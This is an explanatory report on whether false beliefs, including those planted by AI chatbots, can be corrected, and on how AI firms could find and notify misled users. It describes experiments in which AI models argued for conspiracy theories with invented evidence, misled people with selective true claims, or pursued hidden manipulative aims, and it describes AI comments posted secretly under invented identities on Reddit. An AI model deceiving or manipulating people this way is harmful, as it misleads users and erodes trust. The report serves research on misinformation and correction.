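Corrections can wear off within weeks. In the study of myths and facts that Lewandowsky describes, corrections greatly reduced people's belief in myths at first, but some of the belief had returned a week later. Their belief in facts the researchers had confirmed did not fade in the same way. Retrieval failure explains this difference well. Someone who remembers only that a statement sounds familiar will believe it, which is a mistake only if the statement was a myth.

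This suggests that a correction should give people a true sentence to remember. "You can register at the polls on Election Day" is enough even if the Nevada voter remembers nothing else. "It is not too late to register" is also accurate, but if she forgets the "not," she will again believe it is too late.

Reminders can make corrections last longer. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), by Hyunjin Song, Je Hoon Chae and Tim Groeling, found that "accuracy reminders" significantly extended the effect of a correction. The two experiments had nearly 7,000 participants, according to a summary from Song's research group. A single clear message may be enough to correct a false belief about a voting deadline a few days away, but a second message some weeks later makes more sense when the belief is about a medicine that someone takes every day.

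Even a lasting correction may not change what people do. *As a matter of fact, facts don't always matter* (2026), a doctoral dissertation from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, concludes that corrections can debunk a claim but often have a limited effect on attitudes and intentions. A voter who accepts that she can still register may already have made other plans for Election Day, so the correction should also tell her where to go and what to bring.

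### Does repeating a false claim strengthen it?

It is hard to correct a claim without mentioning it. Since repetition makes statements seem truer, psychologists worried that a correction might leave people believing the claim more than before. They called this the familiarity backfire effect.

The worry rested largely on one experiment by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, in which people read a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they misremembered many of the myths as facts and viewed the vaccine less favorably than a comparison group did. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) describes this as the only clear demonstration of the effect, and the researchers never published it. The experiment was still influential. The *Debunking Handbook*, a guide by John Cook and Lewandowsky, advised communicators to state only the facts, without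 mentioning the myth.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find a backfire effect. Lewandowsky and his colleagues did not find one in two studies of their own. A 2017 study reported that correcting vaccine myths backfired, but Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, could not replicate the result. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025), a review, accepts that backfire effects are uncommon but still advises some caution.

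Repeating a claim when retracting it may make the retraction more effective. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they read invented news stories. It found that when a retraction explicitly reminded readers of the claim, the claim influenced them less and they recalled the retraction better. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. This is probably because a reminder makes people notice that the two accounts conflict and replace the retracted one. Johar and Roggeveen suggested much the same about advertising claims.

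Some risk may remain for people who are barely paying attention. Lewandowsky gives the example of someone who hears a correction on the radio while driving and might take in the familiar claim but miss the statement that it is false. The same could happen with an email seen only as a notification preview on a phone, so its subject line should give the right deadline instead of repeating the wrong one.

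The effect of a correction on people who never saw the false claim is less clear. Laurent and colleagues describe a second pair of experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers in which one group read only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. They mentioned the paint and gas as often as people who had read the claim as fact before reading the correction. Connor Desai and Reimers thought the correction had put the idea in their minds. Laurent and colleagues reply that the correction may instead have worked completely on the people who had been misled, since some people mention flammable materials unprompted. If Connor Desai and Reimers are right, a public notice about a wrong deadline could confuse a few voters who had never heard of it, and a message sent only to the people who received the wrong answer would avoid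 this.

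## Can false beliefs planted by an AI system be undone?

False beliefs planted by an AI system can be undone, at least when the correction comes within minutes and people have to read it. In experiments published in 2026, a chatbot talked people into conspiracy theories, and a second conversation that rebutted its false claims left them believing the theories less than they had at the start. Warnings that a video is fake have worked less well, because many viewers who accept the warning still judge people by what the video shows. This difference probably comes more from what the messages told people, and what the researchers asked afterward, than from any special power of video. Few of these experiments checked whether a correction lasts.

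### Talking people into a conspiracy theory and out of it

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. The participants then discussed the theory with an AI model, usually for five to ten minutes. In three of the experiments, the researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to invent evidence.

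All participants whose model had argued for the theory then went through a correction. They read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked with a fresh copy of a model, which could see the whole first conversation and the instructions given to the first model. Its task was to find and rebut each false claim. Afterward, the participants rated the theory a third time.

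The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The second used the standard version, which argued for the theories just as readily.

| Change in belief (points out of 100) | Experiment 1 (1,092 people) | Experiment 2 (814 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After the model argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| From then until after the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Overall, from start to finish | −5.8 | −3.2 |
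| After the model argued against the theory (other participants) | −12.1 | −12.9 |

(The first two rows do not add up exactly to the third because the researchers adjusted the first for people's starting beliefs.)

One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. Their confidence that it does rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. Few people moved that far, but average confidence followed the same pattern.

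Participants ended up below their starting point, but still above the people in the last row, who heard only the case against the theory. Those people finished about 6 points lower in the first experiment and almost 10 points lower in the second. The false claims may still have had some influence after the correction. The difference may also exist because the correction rebutted only particular claims, while the model in the last row could use any argument, including invented ones.

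The fourth experiment tested four of the most advanced models at the time. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14.0 points. GPT-4o, an older model, delivered all of the corrections, and they again reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. A model can therefore apparently correct errors made by a more advanced one.

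In that experiment, people whose model had argued against the theory also had the corrective conversation, and their belief in the theory stayed down. This is reassuring, because if the correction had only made people reject whatever the first model told them, these participants should have moved back toward the theory.

### Why a correction would probably do less in practice

The correction came as soon as the misleading conversation ended, so people had held the false belief for only minutes and had not yet repeated it to friends or made plans around it. They also had to complete the correction to finish the study. If a firm sent the same correction to its users and only one in five read it, a 19.2-point fall in belief among those readers would lower the average across all users by less than 4 points, much less than the original rise of 13.6.

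The correction was also unusually personal, because it answered the claims that each person had read. A firm could do this only if it had kept the conversation. The correction combined an admission that the AI might have misled the person, a step in which the person confirmed this, and a detailed rebuttal. The researchers did not test these parts separately, so a firm that sent only the admission could not count on a similar result. People who have just confirmed that they probably read false claims may also feel some pressure when they give their next answer, as in the debriefings that Clayton and colleagues tested.

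Everyone also began unsure, so the findings apply quite well to the typical chatbot user but much less to someone whose chatbot agreed with a theory she already believed for her own reasons.

Costello and colleagues took the last rating right after the correction, so their results cannot show whether the false belief came back later. Some related evidence suggests that such changes can last. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, also led by Costello, in which conversations with an AI model produced a large and durable fall in people's belief in conspiracy theories. But those people had not heard the opposite case from another AI model immediately beforehand, and an effect that lasts for an old belief may not last for one acquired ten minutes earlier.

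People are unlikely to notice on their own that they need a correction. In the first experiment, participants rated the model's arguments as stronger when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one, and their trust in AI rose more (by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). Those who trusted AI more at the start changed their beliefs more in whichever direction the model argued. This is mildly encouraging for corrections, because the users a chatbot misleads most easily may also be the easiest for another chatbot to correct.

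A misled user may also be less ready to spread a belief than to adopt it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, the proportion rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. Perhaps people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. If this also happens outside the experiment, correcting the chatbot's users would repair more of the damage than one might expect, because they would have passed the belief on to fewer people. Users may be more willing to pass on a false voting deadline, since sharing one isn't embarrassing.

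### Misleading people with true statements

Rebutting each false claim works only if the AI system made false claims. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for the theory, the model failed to do so, often because it began to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Overall, the conversations meant to promote a theory still raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third of the effect without the instruction.

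When the model did argue for a theory, however, it was still about two-thirds as persuasive as before, even though an automated fact-check rated only 5.9% of its supporting claims as false. The first two experiments point the same way. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as in the rest. (The researchers did not assign accuracy at random, so other differences between conversations could play a part.)

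The researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose a chatbot is trying to persuade someone that voting by mail is unsafe. It describes three real convictions for misusing mail ballots but does not mention how many ballots caused no trouble. Each sentence would pass a fact-check, but the listener would still get a badly distorted idea of the risk.

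A firm that checks this conversation claim by claim will find nothing to withdraw. The false part is the conclusion the user drew, which the chatbot may never have stated. To correct it, the firm has to work out what the user probably concluded, say that this is wrong, and supply the facts the chatbot left out. The firm can easily guess wrong about what a particular user concluded.

False claims that an AI system implies without stating are also hard to find, because a program that searches old conversations for false sentences will miss them. The Doan's commercials, which made a true statement about a special ingredient, posed the same problem, as did the implied claims in Johar and Roggeveen's advertising experiments.

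### Who should make the correction

Participants in the conspiracy experiments accepted a correction from an AI model minutes after learning that an AI model had probably misled them. A firm might still wonder whether its own chatbot should correct users or whether they would rather hear from someone else.

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared three sources of correction. They recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favorite dishes. Drew made a false claim about health, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who cannot fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants received a correction from a web page, from Drew, or from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, which posed as an expert.

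| Who corrected the claim | Fall in belief (seven-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness afterward | Drew's expertise afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |

Belief fell a lot in all three groups, and the differences between them were not statistically significant (p = .638). Participants clearly trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself.

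Sen and Lee conclude that the three methods corrected the error equally well, but their experiment is too small to establish this. The reported tests fit a sample of about 102 people, and the paper does not explain what happened to the other 18. With around 34 people in each group, a rough calculation from the averages and their spread suggests that one method could be better than another by as much as a point, or about a third of the whole effect. The experiment does make it unlikely that any of the three methods is useless, at least when people have to read the correction.

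The result on trust is more convincing, although "preserved" slightly overstates it. Self-correction left participants with more trust in Drew than the alternatives did, but their trust may still have fallen, because they rated Drew only at the end and Drew made a mistake in every group. The finding fits the Listerine experiment in which the company looked more trustworthy when its own spokesman made the correction than when a government spokesman did.

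The correction did not show that Drew deserved the trust. The researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction, so Drew had learned nothing, although one participant thought the correction showed that he "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong." A real chatbot that corrects one answer may be just as likely to get the next one wrong. People already tend to follow AI systems that keep making mistakes, so a correction that improves their opinion of the system is partly a risk to them. It clearly benefits the firm, though, and firms that expect to keep their users' trust might be more willing to admit errors.

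People who had told Drew more about themselves also tended to change their minds more, but only when Drew made the correction. Sen and Lee therefore suggest that designers use small talk to prepare users for later corrections. The evidence is thin, since the correlation (r = .38) seems to be based on 33 people. The advice could also backfire, because a chatbot that people feel close to is probably more believable when it is wrong. One participant who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" its lies.

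### Whether corrections teach people to spot the next error

Trusting a chatbot too much would matter less if each correction made people better at catching mistakes. Rani and colleagues tested something close to this with 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged them again. Then they judged new headlines without help.

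The chatbot was very good at correcting particular mistakes. Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points during the conversations, and people who started with the wrong answer changed it 81% of the time. But participants did not get better at judging headlines on their own. Their accuracy on the new headlines at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session.

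The researchers call this pattern a "dependency paradox," but the evidence that the chatbot made people worse at spotting fakes is weaker than the evidence that they didn't get better. No comparison group did the task without a chatbot, so boredom or fatigue could explain the fall in accuracy. When participants judged headlines at the start of a session, before any help, their accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant. The safest reading is that a month of corrections taught people very little about spotting fakes.

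The later sessions also repeated a few headlines from earlier ones, which could have shown whether the original corrections lasted, but the researchers left the repeated headlines out of their main analysis.

Correcting people may conflict with teaching them. In an exploratory analysis, participants judged fake headlines more accurately before getting help if their chatbot tended to ask guiding questions, and less accurately if it tended to give away the answer at once. Someone who needs to know today whether she can still register to vote should get the answer at once, but a firm should not expect that answer to make her harder to mislead tomorrow.

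### Warnings about fake videos

Experiments with deepfakes, which are realistic videos that AI has generated or altered, are less encouraging. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people watched what looked like a secret recording of a local official, John Carter, admitting he had taken a bribe. In the third, a vegan influencer confessed that someone had seen her eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake."

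The second experiment is the most informative, because it also included a real video with an actor and a general warning that deepfakes exist. Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), where zero meant it was impossible to say.

| Warning before the video | Guilt after the fake video | Guilt after the real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
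| General: deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific: this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

People who saw a version in which background noise hid the confession gave an average rating of −0.29. Compared with that group, the specific warning removed about 60% of the fake video's effect, but people who received the warning still leaned toward guilt because of a video they had good reason to ignore.

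Some participants could have disbelieved the warning, so the researchers also looked at those who said afterward that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, these 52 people still gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the group that did not hear the confession. More than half of them said they thought Carter was guilty because of what he said in the video. About half of the equivalent participants in the third experiment reasoned the same way about the influencer.

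Carter does not exist, so participants knew only what the researchers showed them about him, and some may have answered as if they were discussing a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky admit that they cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it.

The general warning did not make people more likely to think that the fake video was fake, but it did make them less sure of Carter's guilt, and it did this for the real video too. It seems to have made people generally more doubtful of good evidence as well as bad. A notice that "some answers may have contained errors" might likewise make users doubt the many correct answers a chatbot has given.

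Two larger experiments, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), confirmed that specific warnings only partly work. In each, 1,250 people saw a fictional report of a hit-and-run accident, and most then saw a deepfake video of a witness blaming a politician. A warning made the politician seem less guilty, but people who received it still rated him guiltier than people who had not seen the video did. In the second experiment, some participants were also told that the witness liked publicity and had convictions for fraud, but this information and the warning together cut the video's effect by only about half.

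Merely saying that AI produced something does even less to undo false beliefs. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, 92% of participants in one experiment believed a label about who had written a political message, but the label did not make the message less persuasive. That is fairly reasonable, since an argument written by an AI system may be sound.

### Corrections after a fake video

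Debriefing people after a deepfake has had better results. In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate to make fake scandals about Irish politicians with easily available tools. The 443 participants encountered a scandal as text, audio or video. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* that 6% of those who read the text version said they remembered the invented event, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a better video made with a paid service.

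The researchers then told participants what was fake. In a follow-up with 300 people, they found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories. According to Hedrih's account, the follow-up took place a week later, and between 86% and 92% of people correctly identified the fake story. This evidence is useful because so few studies wait even a week, but it cannot show how much the debriefing contributed, since the effect of a single fake story might have worn off anyway.

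*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. They showed some participants a deepfake in which a well-known politician said something wildly out of character. Viewers mostly doubted the video but still thought less of the politician. An immediate fact-check that answered the false statements one by one made viewers doubt the video even more but did not improve the politician's reputation. Most of the damage to that reputation had faded by the end of a week.

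So a correction can fix what people believe happened without changing how they feel about it. It can also change false memories less than false beliefs. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, researchers used doctored video clips to persuade 20 people that they had performed actions they had not. After a debriefing, participants believed in the fake actions no more than in other actions they had never performed, but the debriefing did not affect their memories in quite the same way.

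### Exposing manipulation as it happens

A firm could also try to stop a false belief from forming. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted them after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface marked each manipulative reply, and users could click to see the suspect phrase, the tactic behind it and the aim it might serve.

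Without these disclosures, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's aim. With them, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People who saw the disclosures also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less. The disclosures had a smaller effect on whether people planned to follow its advice, so some people apparently recognized the manipulation and meant to take the advice anyway.

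The result shows what good disclosure might achieve, but no firm could copy it directly. The interface could identify the chatbot's tactics because the researchers had the chatbot record its plan before each reply. When they had another AI model label the tactics from the text alone, its labels barely agreed with those of human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. The researchers measured beliefs at the end of the conversation, so it is unclear how long the protection lasts.

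At the end of the experiment, the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do. People who were hearing this for the first time lowered their opinion of the advice, but they still rated it as more accurate, more helpful and less biased than did people who had seen the disclosures during the conversation. The early group had also received far more detail, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the result suggests that a short explanation afterward does not fully undo the impression that manipulative advice leaves.

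### Why some corrections worked and others did not

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| What misled people | When they learned of it | What they learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's case for a conspiracy theory | Right after | Why each false claim was wrong | Belief fell below its starting level |
| A chatbot's false health claim | Minutes after | Why the claim was wrong | Belief fell by about 3 points out of 7 |
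| A manipulative chatbot | During | Its tactics and aims | Belief moved 78% less |
| A fake confession or accusation | Before | That the video was (or probably was) fake | Some influence remained |
| Fake news stories about politicians | Right after | That the stories were fake | No measurable effect a week later |
| A fake political speech | Right after | Why each statement was false | Less belief, same harm to reputation |

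Murphy and colleagues found that fake videos were not consistently more effective than plain text at misleading people, even though people are used to believing what they see. The researchers' debriefing seems to have worked for both. Video may still affect how people respond to a warning. Most viewers in the deepfake experiments who thought a video was fake pointed to something in the picture, such as a visual flaw, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. A viewer who sees no flaw may therefore give the warning little weight. A chatbot's text has no picture to check, so users may have to rely more on what the correction tells them.

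The amount of detail in the correction probably explains more. People warned that the video of John Carter is fake still don't know whether he took a bribe. Spearing and colleagues think people in their own experiments filled a similar gap with the accusation they had just heard. The corrective conversations gave people an explanation of what was wrong with each claim and something to believe instead. Rani and colleagues cite a direct test of this, in which an AI model had no effect when it tried to argue people out of conspiracy theories without presenting counterevidence. DISARM supplied no facts about the topic, but its explanations of how each message was meant to influence the reader were much more detailed than a label.

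The timing of the warnings is harder to interpret. A warning before a video may help viewers discount the content as they watch, but it also meant that participants in those experiments saw the false material, a confession, just before answering questions. In the chatbot experiments, the correction came last. Some of the difference in results may therefore reflect what participants had seen most recently. If so, the chatbot corrections would look less effective after a week.

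Combining a general warning with a later correction may work better than using either alone. Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment on a misleading article written by an AI system. A warning that such systems make errors did not help by itself, but it made a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the article's influence. The standard notice under a chatbot's answers might therefore make any correction the firm has to send later more effective.

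Finally, the researchers asked different questions. Costello and colleagues asked people directly whether the theory they had just heard rebutted was true, and a direct question reminds people of the correction. Participants in the deepfake experiments had to infer whether a man was guilty, and Hameleers's team asked people how they felt about a politician. The conspiracy experiments might have shown more lingering influence if participants had been asked indirect questions like those in the warehouse-fire experiments. For example, they could have been asked whether the officials in the supposed plot deserved to lose their jobs.

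A wrong voting deadline has most of the features that made corrections succeed, but an accusation against a real person is much harder to correct. If a chatbot falsely tells a voter that a local candidate once took a bribe, the voter may accept a later correction, remember that the story was false, and still feel slightly uneasy about the candidate when voting.

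## Can the people who were misled be found and told?

An AI firm can often find the people it has misled, but it will probably correct the beliefs of only a small share of them. To find and tell them, it needs a stored copy of the conversation, a way to recognize the error and a way to contact the user, and any of these may be missing. Many people will then ignore the message. In a large study of class-action notices, recipients opened about one in six of the emails that reached them. A notice inside the chatbot would probably work better, although there is much less evidence for that.

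### Finding one error in many conversations

A chatbot can give the same wrong answer in many different words. One Nevada voter might read that registration closed on a certain date, while another might read that she has missed the cutoff. A third might get a list of steps that leaves out same-day registration. A voter's question may not mention Nevada, because some chatbots work out a user's location from her internet connection.

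The firm would therefore have to search by meaning. It could collect every stored conversation about registering to vote in Nevada, then have an AI model judge whether each answer was wrong. Staff could check a random sample of the conversations left out to estimate how many errors the search had missed. Providers already run automated searches for other purposes. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company's systems look across many requests for signs of espionage or extortion.

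If the chatbot got a simple fact wrong, the firm could skip the second step and write to everyone who had asked about registration in Nevada. People who had received the right answer would only lose a few seconds reading it again. The second step matters much more if the chatbot falsely accused a candidate of taking a bribe, because a correction sent to the wrong people could spread the accusation to people who had never seen it.

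### How long providers keep conversations

The terms for the main consumer chatbots appear in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. As of late 2026, they work roughly as follows.

| Chatbot | Ordinary chats linked to an account | Chats the firm may keep without that link |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chats it has already de-identified |
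| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user chooses another period or deletes them | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to 3 years |
| Claude | No fixed limit, but up to 30 days after the user deletes them | De-identified chats, for up to 5 years, if the user allows training |

All three firms make exceptions for legal and security reasons. Someone who signs in and doesn't delete her chats can usually be traced for months, which is long enough to notify her of most errors about voting.

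Temporary chats are deleted sooner than ordinary ones. OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days, and Google keeps them with the user's account for 72 hours. Google applies the same 72-hour limit to the chats of people who have turned off the setting that saves their activity. If Google discovered an error after a week, it could no longer find these users.

As the last column of the table shows, removing the link to an account protects people's privacy, but it also means that a firm could read and accurately count thousands of its own wrong answers yet have no way to notify the people who received them.

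A firm also cannot individually contact people who use its chatbot without an account. Google, for example, does not connect signed-out use of Gemini with a Google account. The firm could still show a notice to everyone who opens the chatbot from Nevada, since that requires no stored conversations.

### When another business runs the chatbot

When a deployer such as a bank or newspaper runs the chatbot, the provider may have a record of the misleading answer but not know who read it. The deployer knows its customers but may not have kept the chatbot's answers.

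The provider's copy does not last long either. By default, OpenAI keeps logs from its developer interface for up to 30 days. Approved business customers can choose "zero data retention," under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's responses. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering this option with its most advanced models.

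From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required conversations with its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had no data retention. When customers used those models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the conversations stayed with the cloud provider, so a third company might hold the evidence. Anthropic later softened the rule and said such customers would be able to keep the data on their own servers.

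Both companies designed these policies to detect dangerous misuse, not to correct errors, and a polite answer with the wrong registration deadline would not look like misuse. OpenAI is testing a system that looks for misuse in conversations without showing them to its staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that the company would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. A similar system might be able to search a deployer's records for a known error and tell the deployer which customers to contact. Without such a system, a provider can only warn its deployers and hope that they have kept their own records.

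### Copies of the answer

Correcting the original conversation does not correct copies of the false information saved elsewhere. Google warns that deleting a chat does not delete information that Gemini has already passed to other apps. ChatGPT can also save a file separately from the chat, so the file remains after the chat is deleted. If a user asked the chatbot to put a deadline in her calendar and the date was wrong, the calendar may still send her a reminder after she has forgotten where the date came from.

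The provider knows even less about copies that people make themselves, such as a flyer with the wrong date. It can ask the original user to warn anyone she has passed the answer to, but it cannot tell whether she does.

### The privacy cost

People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and money. The longer a firm keeps these conversations, the more there is for someone to steal, leak or demand in court. During a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order stopped applying to new conversations on September 26, 2025. Conversations that a firm keeps to send corrections would be open to similar demands.

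Searching for the people who were misled creates a second risk, because it produces a list that could expose private information about them. A list of people who asked how to register to vote in Nevada would show roughly who had not yet registered, which a political campaign might want badly. A list of people who received wrong advice about HIV medicine would be far more sensitive. An email correcting that advice could also reveal the user's question to a partner or employer who shares the inbox. A notice that appears only after the user signs in to the chatbot is less likely to be seen by someone else.

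Firms can reduce these risks by letting software do the searching and restricting staff access. Under Anthropic's rules for its most capable models, for example, no employee can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can see them through a controlled process, such as after an automated system flags possible harm, and a log records each time they do.

For ordinary accounts, the added loss of privacy seems modest, since the firm would only be searching conversations it already keeps. The loss would be much greater if the firm had to start storing temporary chats or overrule a business that had chosen zero retention. Those users have asked the firm not to keep what they said, and the chance to correct a wrong voting deadline is probably not a good enough reason to ignore them.

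### How people respond to notices

Email is the obvious way to contact many users, and the FTC's settlements with the prison-calling business and the AI firm Workado both required it. But people ignore a lot of email.

The best figures come from American class actions, in which courts often require notices to everyone who may be owed money. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) uses data on 149 settlements, collected from seven companies that administer them. In most of these cases, people had to file a claim to get paid.

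| Notice | Undeliverable | Recipients who filed a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Packet by post | 12% | 10% |
| Postcard | 12% | 6% |
| Email | 15% | 3% |

The claims rates understate how effective notices are, because someone can read a notice and decide that $20 is not worth the paperwork. With a correction, people only have to read it. For ten of the email campaigns, the staff also knew how many people had opened the message, which was 17% of recipients on average. This average excludes one very large case with an opening rate about five times as high.

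The table does not prove that post works better than email, because firms that send packets may have closer relationships with their customers or better records of them. Settlements that sent at least one reminder had more than double the claims rate of those that contacted people only once, but only 15 sent reminders, and they may have differed in other ways.

In a separate experiment, FTC staff showed members of an online panel different versions of a settlement email. Mentioning the class action in the subject line helped people understand what the email was about but made them less willing to open it. Even so, only 38% understood its purpose from the inbox, and 49% did after seeing the email itself. Some suspected it was not genuine.

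A message from an AI firm about voting, sent days before an election, could easily look like a scam, which is another reason to put the right answer in the subject line. Someone who reads only the subject line "Nevada voters can register on Election Day" still gets the correction, and can check it with the state election office without clicking on anything.

#### Product recalls

Recalls are harder to complete, because people have to return, repair or throw away something they own. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission put the correction rate for recalled products already in consumers' hands at about 6%. Many of these products are cheap, and the seller often doesn't know who bought them. Car recalls have a much higher correction rate, partly because manufacturers can write to the registered owners. An AI firm whose users have accounts is more like a carmaker in this respect, although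 users may find a wrong answer less urgent than a faulty brake.

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires firms that recall a dangerous product to directly contact every affected consumer they can identify. Firms must use any personal data they hold on customers to do this. If they cannot reach everyone, they must also publicize the recall more widely.

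The regulation also controls the wording of the notice. The notice may not play down the risk with terms such as "voluntary" or "precautionary," or by mentioning that there have been no reported accidents. An AI firm might be tempted to write that "a small number of responses may have been affected." Even if that were true, a voter who read it would naturally assume that the response she got was unaffected.

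### Notices on social media

Social media companies have already found users by what they had seen or shared. In January 2018, Twitter began emailing Americans who had followed, retweeted or liked accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, around the 2016 election. It first counted about 678,000 people and later raised the number to about 1.4 million. Twitter told them that they had interacted with a Russian account but not which of the account's claims were false, and it had already removed the posts.

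In April 2020, Facebook announced similar messages for people who had liked, reacted to or commented on harmful COVID-19 misinformation that it had since removed. The messages linked to a World Health Organization page about common myths, but did not identify the post until later that year. People who had only read a false post received nothing, although they must have greatly outnumbered those who reacted to it. A chatbot firm's log would also include users who read a false answer without responding to it.

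Facebook could also target corrections more precisely when its own reputation was at stake. Avaaz's *Correcting the Record* (2020) cites a Bloomberg report that the company tracked hoaxes about itself, prepared rebuttals and showed them to users who had shared the hoaxes.

Avaaz, a campaign group, wants platforms to send a correction to everyone who has seen a false post. To test the idea, it commissioned an experiment by the political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood. About 2,000 Americans, recruited by the polling firm YouGov, scrolled through an imitation of Facebook's news feed containing up to five false posts. They then scrolled through a second feed, which for some of them included corrections from fact-checkers among the ordinary posts.

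On average, 49.4% fewer people believed a false post if they had also seen its correction. The reduction ranged from 42%, for a claim that workers need protective suits to install 5G towers, to 61.5%, for an insult to Republican voters falsely attributed to Donald Trump. The reduction was about the same among Democrats (47%) and Republicans (50%).

Avaaz had an interest in this result and built the imitation feed. But Porter and Wood specialize in corrections and later published the work in the Journal of Politics. The fall of about half is also fairly consistent with other research on corrections. The greater weakness is that the second feed followed the first within a single survey, so nobody had to come back to Facebook a week later to see the correction. According to George Washington University's *Corrections On Facebook News Feed Reduces Misinformation*, the researchers also acknowledged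 that their imitation could not reproduce the influence of friends.

In Avaaz's earlier tests of the design, more than half of the participants did not believe the corrections, because they had never heard of Facebook issuing any. An AI firm could face the same reaction the first time it admits an error in this way. It would help if users already knew what a genuine correction looked like and where to expect one.

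In the same survey, 68.4% of 1,000 people agreed that Facebook should tell users when they had been targeted with disinformation and give them corrections. This suggests that most people would welcome such a message, but the question did not cover whether they would let a company search their private conversations to send it.

### How Reddit users learned about the Zurich experiment

In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich could quite easily have identified the people they had deceived, but they did not tell them individually. From November 2024 to March 2025, they had secretly used AI to argue with people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to The Decoder, the AI wrote 1,783 comments under invented identities that included a rape victim and a trauma counselor. Users publicly credited these comments 137 times with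 changing their views.

The researchers had nearly everything they needed to notify people. They had a record of each comment, and they knew which identities were invented and which account each comment had answered. Reddit lets users send each other private messages. The university's ethics committee had also advised the team to inform participants as much as possible. Yet 404 Media reported that the users had not been told.

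The researchers wrote to the forum's volunteer moderators in March. The moderators complained to the university and waited about a month for its response before telling the community on April 26. Their post, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), explained what had happened, described several of the invented identities and listed 13 accounts. The moderators left these accounts' comments up so that people could see what they had replied to.

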